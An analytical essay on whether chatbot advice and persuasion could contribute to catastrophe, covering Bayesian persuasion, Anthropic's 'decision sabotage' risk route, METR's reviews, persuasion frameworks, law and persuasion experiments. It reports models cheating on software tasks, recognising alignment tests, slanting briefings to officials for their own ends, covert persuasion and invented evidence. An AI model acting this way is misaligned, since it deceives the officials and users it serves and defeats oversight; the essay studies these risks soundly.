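Gwern's remarks about human checking are a better reply to Karnofsky. The more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Gwern also takes from Armstrong the point that a summary can leave out the one drawback that would have mattered to the user. Google Maps is a poor example of harmless advice, because so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Gwern describes these drivers as "appendages" of the software. They followed the directions because the directions were usually good, without needing to be persuaded or deceived. The damage is small because the worst likely result is a traffic jam, which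 drivers can see for themselves.

### What a careful listener can be talked into

Economists have worked out how much a biased adviser can achieve with a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the results in full. The judge knows all this, including what the prosecutor wants.

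Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people then get a bad report. The judge knows that half of the people with a bad report are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60 even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

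No investigation could get more than 60. A rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to what she believed before, because if she could predict which way the evidence would move her, she should have moved already. Here she ends up 50 per cent sure in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages 30 per cent. If she convicts in a share *q* of cases, and is at least 50 per cent sure each time, her average belief is at least 0.5 × *q*. That can't exceed 0.3, so:

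*q* ≤ prior belief / threshold = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 per cent

So the prosecutor can't change what the judge believes on average, but he can double the number of convictions. The judge is no worse off by her own standards, because she still gets 70 of the 100 cases right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor's skill harms the 30 innocent defendants she convicts.

In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this model could help people learn safely from a persuasive AI. Applying it to chatbot users is an inference, not an experimental finding, but the formula helps show which decisions are easier to sway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that self-certification is the better policy and will choose whichever policy looks better. A biased adviser could get self-certification chosen up to 80 per cent of the time.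 Now suppose that a general would launch nuclear missiles only if 95 per cent sure that an attack was under way, and initially puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The adviser could get the general to launch at most about 1 time in 950. This supports the sceptics about drastic acts in normal times. In a crisis, when the general already thinks an attack is 30 per cent likely, the limit rises to about 32 per cent.

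The adviser gains only because the judge has to choose between two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow also discuss a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and chooses her best estimate of what is good for society. A lobbyist can't move her average policy, because it equals her average belief, which he can't change. He does best to pay for a fully revealing study if he largely shares her aims, and for no study otherwise.

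How much of this carries over to chatbots depends on three assumptions. One is commitment, meaning that the prosecutor has to settle on a method and report what it finds. A chatbot can leave findings out or make them up, but this weakens its influence over a rational listener, who will discount reports that could be false. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the adviser more than communication with commitment, so 60 per cent is still the maximum.

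The ceiling disappears if the listener doesn't know how the adviser selects information. If the judge wrongly believes that the investigation is perfectly reliable, the prosecutor can report guilt every time and she will convict all 100 defendants. A chatbot user is probably closer to this position. The way a model selects its answers is fixed between updates, which is a kind of commitment, but users can't see how it does so. But a user who wrongly suspects a chatbot of bias will be hard to influence and will miss some good advice.

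The theorem also assumes that people update their beliefs correctly, but they can update too little or too much. Simon's point about settled opinions suggests that they often update too little. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening with a language model that argued against their initial position. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade, so there seemed little point in arguing with it. But an adviser's refusal to change its mind is no evidence that it is right. People may argue harder about questions that matter more to them than when to exercise.

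Two people who answered Tadepalli's question in 2022 had similar doubts. Eric Neyman pointed out that the model assumes the adviser is truthful, when getting an AI to be truthful is the harder problem. Charlie Steiner added that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update correctly.

One result favours the sceptics more than it first appears to, because the judge is only just persuaded when she convicts, and even slight evidence of innocence would change her mind. If the prosecutor expects a good defence lawyer and so has to make her 75 per cent sure, he can win convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.75, or 40 per cent, of cases. Committees limit persuasion in a similar way. If all the members see the same report and one whose vote is essential needs to be 90 per cent sure, the limit is 33 per cent. But Kamenica and Gentzkow say their method doesn't extend easily to listeners who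 care about what the others do and receive private messages, as committee members would if each consulted a chatbot alone.

### Powerful listeners and more capable models

Most of the sceptics' evidence is about average effects on ordinary people using current models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 senior officials each ask a chatbot about one close decision a year, and that it changes the outcome for 1 in 100 of them. That would change twenty government decisions a year, yet an experiment with 2,000 participants would barely detect an effect of that size. Almost none of those decisions would come close to causing a catastrophe, but one could still matter enormously even if the average effect is small. We also can't infer much from voters' resistance to campaign texts about how officials respond to advice they asked for.

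Future models may also be far more persuasive. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) places today's AI within the human range but thinks it could well exceed the best humans soon, and considers this important in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that works on a decision-maker and also on their allies, constituents and social media. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the truth would prevail, since people have a poor record of changing their minds when everyone they trust believes something false. It also leaves open how much rival AIs would help, because they might not be in a position to catch each other's lies. A chatbot that talks to only one official can't exert this kind of influence, but one that the official's staff, party and voters all use might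 come closer.

In the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one participant doubts that an AI would need exceptional skill at persuasion. Like Carlsmith's clever chimpanzees, it could gain influence by being visibly useful to decision-makers, who would come to trust it. This avoids most of the obstacles that Simon and Tadepalli describe, because the decision-makers seek the AI's advice willingly and have good reason to listen. But it is slow, because the AI would have to give good advice for a long time before it had enough trust to misuse, and its developer might replace the model several times before then.

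## The view that the stakes depend on who is listening

People who take the middle view agree with the sceptics that most conversations with a chatbot can't contribute to a catastrophe, but they think a few can, depending on who reads the answer. The page of reasons for self-certification that the official got would have been harmless in a pupil's essay.

The stakes of an answer depend on the reader's power, meaning how much their decisions can affect, and on their *reliance*, meaning how far they follow the advice rather than their own check of it. The expected effect of an answer is roughly the chance that it changes what the reader does, multiplied by how much that change matters. For example, a minister who has experts check every suggestion hardly relies on a chatbot, despite having a lot of power. A teenager may believe everything it tells them but lack the power to start a war.

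On this view, a single bad answer to one powerful reader may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary users can also matter, but only collectively, if a systematic bias in the AI's answers moves enough of them the same way.

Some AI companies and lawmakers already work with parts of this view, though often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

### Anthropic's government pathway

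*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a trial assessment of the catastrophic harm that Anthropic's models might help cause on their own initiative. It includes influence over governments among nine routes to catastrophe. Karnofsky, a co-author, had earlier argued for tool AI. That argument doesn't conflict with the report, because it concerned software with no aim of its own.

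On the government route, which Anthropic calls "decision sabotage", a model would slant the information that reaches important officials, perhaps to get more access for itself. The government needn't cause a catastrophe directly. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to acts that could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more.

Anthropic thinks most of the risk comes from the use of its models at leading AI developers, and a large majority of the rest from their use in governments. It compares these risks by how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest acts would be. One well-hidden flaw in code might be enough to help a later model, but it would be hard to write. Slanting a government's decisions would take less skill but many more attempts.

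Besides the apparent lack of consistent bad goals, Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk is low. It expects governments, especially legislatures, to adopt new technology cautiously. It also thinks staff who use a model would have a fair chance of noticing sabotage, either in the model's visible reasoning or because some of its recommendations would be clumsy or inexplicable.

The stakes depend partly on how cautious the listener is, and Anthropic has become less confident in governments' caution as a protection. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) called this protection strong, because caution would prevent the "extremely widespread adoption" that a model would need. By February 2026 Anthropic called it moderate and wrote of "high-leverage adoption" instead. The new wording fits the middle view better, because even forty users could give a model leverage over a government if they held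 the right positions.

Part of this protection also weakens as models improve. Anthropic points out that AI models don't have a public reputation for being highly reliable, which makes officials less likely to depend on them. A developer that makes its model more reliable will presumably lose that safeguard, even if no one understands the model's goals any better than before.

Some evidence suggests that government staff already give models important work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes employees and contractors who used Claude to query surveillance databases and to automate work that once required teams of analysts. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than waiting for its most powerful ones. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making this surveillance cheaper and more efficient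 but wasn't fundamentally changing whom governments target. That suggests people still choose the targets. But analysts decide much of what their superiors read, so a model that does analysts' work could slant a decision.

Anthropic also lists findings that would undermine its own assessment. One is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relies so heavily on any language model, whether Claude or another, that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Including other models is sensible, since a government that relies on one company's chatbot could easily come to rely on another's. The spying cases probably don't meet the condition, because nothing in Axios' account shows that a model influenced a major decision. But they show that it would be hard to tell when the condition had been met, because a government can go from using a model for faster searches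 to relying on it heavily without deciding to.

### What METR made of the argument

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed both of Anthropic's assessments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed with the case about governments and found it sufficient. It was less satisfied five months later, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

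| | Pilot, October 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from the model's lack of bad goals | Strong | Strong |
| Protection from governments' limited use | Strong | Moderate |
| Protection from monitoring | Moderate | Weak |
| METR on the reasoning | Sufficient | Significant issues |
| METR on the claim that this route adds little risk | Agree | Mostly agree |

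METR uses "significant issues" to mean problems that create real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Here the case relied too heavily on Anthropic's alignment tests, which put a model in invented situations to check for signs of bad goals. METR expects that models can often recognise such situations as artificial. If they can, good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The reviewers also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs.

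Cheating on a software task is very different from slanting advice to a cabinet, and METR doesn't treat the two as equivalent. Its criticism matters more for governments than for most of the other routes because the other protections are weaker there. If an AI company's tests miss a bad goal in a model that writes the company's code, engineers may still catch the faulty code. With a model that briefs officials, the remaining protections are the officials' caution, which Anthropic now rates as moderate, and monitoring, which it rates as weak.

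METR still agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about sabotage that causes visible damage, but weaker evidence about advice, because an official who received a slanted briefing would have had no incident to report.

These reviews weren't fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the second. METR reports that it rephrased one minor point at Anthropic's request, to reveal less about how the company trains its models, and that none of its main conclusions depended on that point.

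### The 2026 updates

Anthropic dropped the government route from its next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April. It considered only six routes for Claude Mythos Preview, all of them inside Anthropic, because it had released the model only to a small set of customers. That is a good reason if risk grows with the number of users. On the middle view, who the customers are matters more than how many there are, and a small set could include the most powerful listeners. The update also left out honest mistakes, as the August report later did. An official's rules will be just as bad if the chatbot misleads the official by accident, so a developer that worried mainly about the listener would have included mistakes.

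The August 2026 report restored the route under the name "undermining decisions within major governments". Anthropic again argued that outside organisations probably use its models less, and more cautiously, than it does. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its individual claims implied a very low risk but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The report covered events up to mid-July, so it does not include the spying cases that Axios described in September.

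Anthropic called its strongest model at the time Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it externally. No government would therefore be taking the model's advice directly.

Outsiders have examined this part of the argument less since March. METR's May review (2026) covered only the risks of automated research. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't requested one for the August report.

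Mowshowitz also doubts that a list of eight routes can show that a model is safe, because preparing for every danger on a list teaches little about the dangers missing from it. This is a fair objection to the government route in particular, since governments aren't the only powerful listeners. Judges, central bankers and the heads of banks or drug companies also make major decisions, and some of them may be less cautious about new technology than a legislature.

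AI researchers are powerful listeners too. In a 2025 review, METR criticized Anthropic for concentrating on how a model might spoil or slow down particular experiments and paying too little attention to how it might steer a team's research in an unhelpful direction. A model could do that entirely by talking. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it expected monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code. A suggestion to study something else is harder to judge than a flaw in code, because it may be bad advice or just a matter of taste.

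### Two companies' rules on persuasion

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both had to decide whether a model's skill at persuasion is dangerous in itself. Each company has a framework that lists the abilities it monitors and what it will do if a model acquires them.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The top level of its persuasion scale was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest, which is close to the strong version of the view that words alone are dangerous. A model's level didn't depend on who was listening. A model that was very good at persuading finance ministers but not most people would have ranked below one that could persuade almost anyone, even if only schoolchildren used the second model.

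OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories when it revised the framework in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion through other measures, such as its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either happens at once or can't be undone.

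Persuasion fits the last of these conditions badly, because opinions usually change slowly and people can change them back. But decisions based on those opinions may have irreversible effects. If laboratories with lax rules let a virus escape, the government can restore inspections the next day, but it can't recall the virus. OpenAI's condition therefore works better for public opinion than for advice given to a single official. The measures OpenAI chose instead are also aimed mostly at people who misuse a chatbot. Only the rules for the model's own behaviour would apply to a chatbot that slanted its advice without being asked.

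Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. This is much closer to the middle view, because whether an ability counts depends on where people use it. But DeepMind treats the threshold mainly as a question of misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others.

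DeepMind's definition depends heavily on which contexts are "identified" as high-stakes. An election is easy to identify as high-stakes, unlike an inquiry about how to certify laboratories. If DeepMind tests a model only in obviously important contexts, it may miss the obscure technical decisions that are easiest to influence.

In Europe the difference between the two companies is smaller than their frameworks suggest. Both companies and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that the makers of the most capable models must always assess. The Code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", the same two kinds of listener that the middle view picks out. But words like "strategic" and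 "targeting" suggest that someone is aiming at a result, so the description fits a planned campaign well and a misaligned model fairly well, but hardly fits a bias that nobody intended.

### When the law treats advice as a decision

Courts and lawmakers dealt with influential advice from machines before chatbots were common. They worried mostly about unfair treatment of individuals, so their rules are of little use for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. But the rules can help us judge when advice is influential enough to deserve the same scrutiny as an action.

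The clearest example is a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. A German lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. EU data protection law restricts decisions made by a machine alone that seriously affect a person, and it gives people a right to some explanation of them. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

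The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's step counted, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

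SCHUFA's software is a clear example of a system with no tools. It couldn't refuse a loan, move money or write to the applicant. The Court treated its output as a decision because of how other people habitually used it.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a lower standard. It lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, policing, border control and help for judges. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is exempt from the strict rules if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's examples include a system that does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. The strict rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these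 uses to as late as December 2027.

The US government has a similar rule for its own agencies. A White House memorandum of April 2025 calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, critical infrastructure or safety. The label can apply even when a person oversees the decision. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, which have their own rules, so it leaves out many of the officials whose decisions could contribute most directly to mass death.

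All three rules consider how far a person's decision follows from the output, not whether the software can act without that person. But they require different degrees of influence, and the difference matters in the case of the official with the laboratory rules. Suppose the official has spent a month reading reports from inspectors and scientists, finds the two policies almost equally good, and asks a chatbot on the last afternoon. The chatbot recommends self-certification and the official chooses it. The answer materially influenced the outcome, since the official might have chosen inspections without it. But it was hardly the principal basis for the decision, which rested mostly on the month of reading. A standard that covers only the main reason for a decision will miss advice that tips a close one, and a slanted adviser would have its best chance with close decisions.

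The lower standard also has a drawback. Officials consult search engines, newspapers and one another, and any of these may tip a close decision. If every source that does so counts as high-risk, the label stops being useful.

The European list wouldn't cover the laboratory case anyway, because it doesn't include helping to write safety regulations. Lawmakers chose uses of AI that might wrong a particular person, such as a job applicant or an asylum seeker. An official who asks for advice about laboratories isn't deciding whether to refuse someone a job or asylum. Any harm would come later, to people who had no part in the decision and wouldn't know that a chatbot had influenced it.

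### Reliance is hard to see from inside a chat

The main practical objection to the middle view is that a chatbot's developer usually can't tell who is listening. The official's question about inspections could have come from a student or a novelist. Even if the developer knew the user's job, it wouldn't know what happened after the chat ended, such as whether the official copied the answer into a draft law or forgot it.

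Anthropic admitted a version of this problem in its 2025 pilot, writing that customers who build its models into their own software "will not always be transparent with the model (or with us)" about the effects the software can have in the world. Its 2026 assessment adds that limited visibility into government use makes it hard to test models in realistic enough conditions. The company was concerned that hostile states might try to plant hidden behaviour in a model, but testing is just as hard if the behaviour arises by accident.

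A developer could try to guess which users are powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people who ask about laboratory policy is an official with a say in it, and that a filter recognises 90 per cent of these officials but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it will flag about 100 who are not officials and, on average, 0.9 who are. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged users will be officials.

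Whether this makes the filter useless depends on how the developer uses it. Refusing to answer a hundred students to protect one official would be absurd. But giving all of them a more balanced answer, with the strongest case for each policy, would have few drawbacks and might be better for the students as well. The middle view can still work when the developer is quite unsure who is listening, as long as the extra care has few drawbacks.

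Telling the chatbot that it is talking to someone important creates a further difficulty. A well-meaning model can use the information to be more careful. But Mowshowitz worried about a model that goes wrong precisely when it has something to gain, and such a model would learn from the same message that it had an opportunity. It therefore seems safer to apply the extra checks outside the model, or to test it on important subjects regardless of who is asking.

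A better reply to the objection is that someone other than the developer often knows who is using an AI and for what. A ministry knows which of its staff use a chatbot and for which decisions. The US memorandum relies on this by making the agency that uses the AI judge whether it is high-impact. Developers can also sell governments a separate product and so at least know who the audience is. Anthropic has a version of its models called Claude Gov, and its February 2026 company-wide report has a separate section on whether that version is aligned.

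An institution can also measure reliance without knowing what anyone was thinking, as the German court did when it compared scores with refusals. But the rate of agreement between advice and decisions can mislead. If an adviser is right in 95 cases out of 100 and officials accept 95 of its 100 recommendations, they may have checked everything carefully and rejected the five bad ones, or they may have accepted all five bad ones and rejected five good ones for no good reason. The rate of agreement is the same, but only the second group's reliance is dangerous. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out later which recommendations were bad, or test the officials with a few known mistakes.

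This works for credit scores and benefit claims, where the same kind of decision comes up thousands of times. The decisions that could contribute to a catastrophe are mostly rare, and years may pass before anyone knows whether they were mistakes. It also doesn't help when an official asks a chatbot at home, on a private account, and brings the conclusion to work in a memo, because the developer doesn't know the user is an official and the ministry doesn't know the memo drew on a chatbot's answer.

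## How much conversations with AI change beliefs and actions

A ministry may never learn that a chatbot's answer shaped one of its decisions. Researchers can measure such influence directly by randomly assigning some people to talk to a chatbot and comparing them with the rest. Most of these experiments have studied the public's views on political questions, and their results seem to conflict. In several, about ten minutes of conversation moved opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, but in another, eight weeks of using a slanted chatbot barely moved them.

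### People who agree to talk

The largest experiments tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues (707 in total) with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, people who talked to a model ended up 9.4 points closer to its side than the control group. Many people moving a little can produce this average, so it doesn't mean that 9 per cent of them changed sides.

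Larger models persuaded better, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant mattered more: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a *reward model*, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A model can therefore become much more persuasive without a large gain in intelligence.

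Of eight strategies, filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

Tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points, even when the model was given the person's age, politics and reasons for their first answer. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the idea that an AI could find the exact words that would persuade a particular person. But a chatbot could learn much more about a regular user in a year than a few facts and a short written answer.

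The two teams disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign adverts on three policies and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Chatbots did persuade people in these experiments, but not always more than older methods did.

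Some of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate. When told to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in only 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at first, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

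### Champions, canvassers and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

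The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed.

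Per word, these models persuaded about as well as a very good human, and their advantage came from writing more. People who argue that words alone are dangerous say an AI could become better than any person at *choosing* words. An advantage in quantity is less frightening, but it could still sway the official with the laboratory rules, who got a full page of reasons within seconds.

The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments comparing AI with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers asked again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. Fading protects people well against a slow change in values, but not against being persuaded into a decision they make the same day.

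### Votes, petitions and donations

A person can agree with a statement without changing their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for one of the main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, reports that the US conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The shift was larger among people who opposed the candidate the model argued for. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about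 six minutes of conversation.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Talking with a pro-Harris model raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with a pro-Trump model raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the model had to avoid facts and evidence. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that all these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They also faced no consequences for saying how they would vote.

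Although the models were told to stay factual, they made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. This difference appeared across countries and models, and nobody had asked for it, so chatbots from several companies can evidently share an unintended bias.

Getting people to act is a harder test of persuasion than changing their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signatures counted only if people went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about something neutral.

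The conversations that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques added 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

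This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Settled opinions make people hard to convert, but they may make it easier to get people to act. A chatbot that favoured lax laboratory rules could encourage officials who already disliked inspections to act on that view, without trying to persuade the inspectors. But signing a petition is a small act, and nobody has shown that the same techniques would work for an act that could get an official fired.

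The results for donations were similar. In the experiments with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

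### Arguing for something false

Stafford's hope that persuasion through facts would favour the truth has had a fairly direct test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The normal version, with its safeguards, was about as persuasive as the one without them in both directions.

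People seem to respond to claims that look like facts, because they can't check them during a conversation. In the experiments with human experts, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up.

The truth did have some advantages. Sixteen per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. When a model corrected the false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but in ordinary use somebody has to notice the error before it can be corrected.

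Telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut the increase in belief it produced when arguing for conspiracy theories to 4.6 points. When it argued against them, it still lowered belief by 11 points. The remaining increase came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

Newer models differed widely. When the researchers asked them to argue for a theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists instructions to mislead people. That resistance helps against a dishonest customer, but less if training has biased the model.

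### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. Covert persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position during a conversation about something else without disclosing that it is doing so, is harder to study because researchers need a chatbot that people really use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began so that it would be familiar.

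The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It was to do this only where the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 kept the normal version. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, and everyone else had a chat about autumn. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

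The chatbot had a good chance of persuading people about basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might also want to promote the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. This effect is only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 0.069. A single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point.

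Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. They estimated that the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is not distinguishable from zero. They estimated that the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points (interval about 17 to 25).

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted version had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Still, 40 per cent never encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

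The chatbot's persuasive remarks also had little effect on the people who read them. Among people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion got more than twice as many persuasive remarks as people whose conversations had offered the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

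People with the slanted version were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't trust it measurably less or send it fewer messages during the experiment, although the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay. Suspicion may also make a chatbot less persuasive. When DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue for the consensus among economists, it was less persuasive to participants who had heard that it was politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026).

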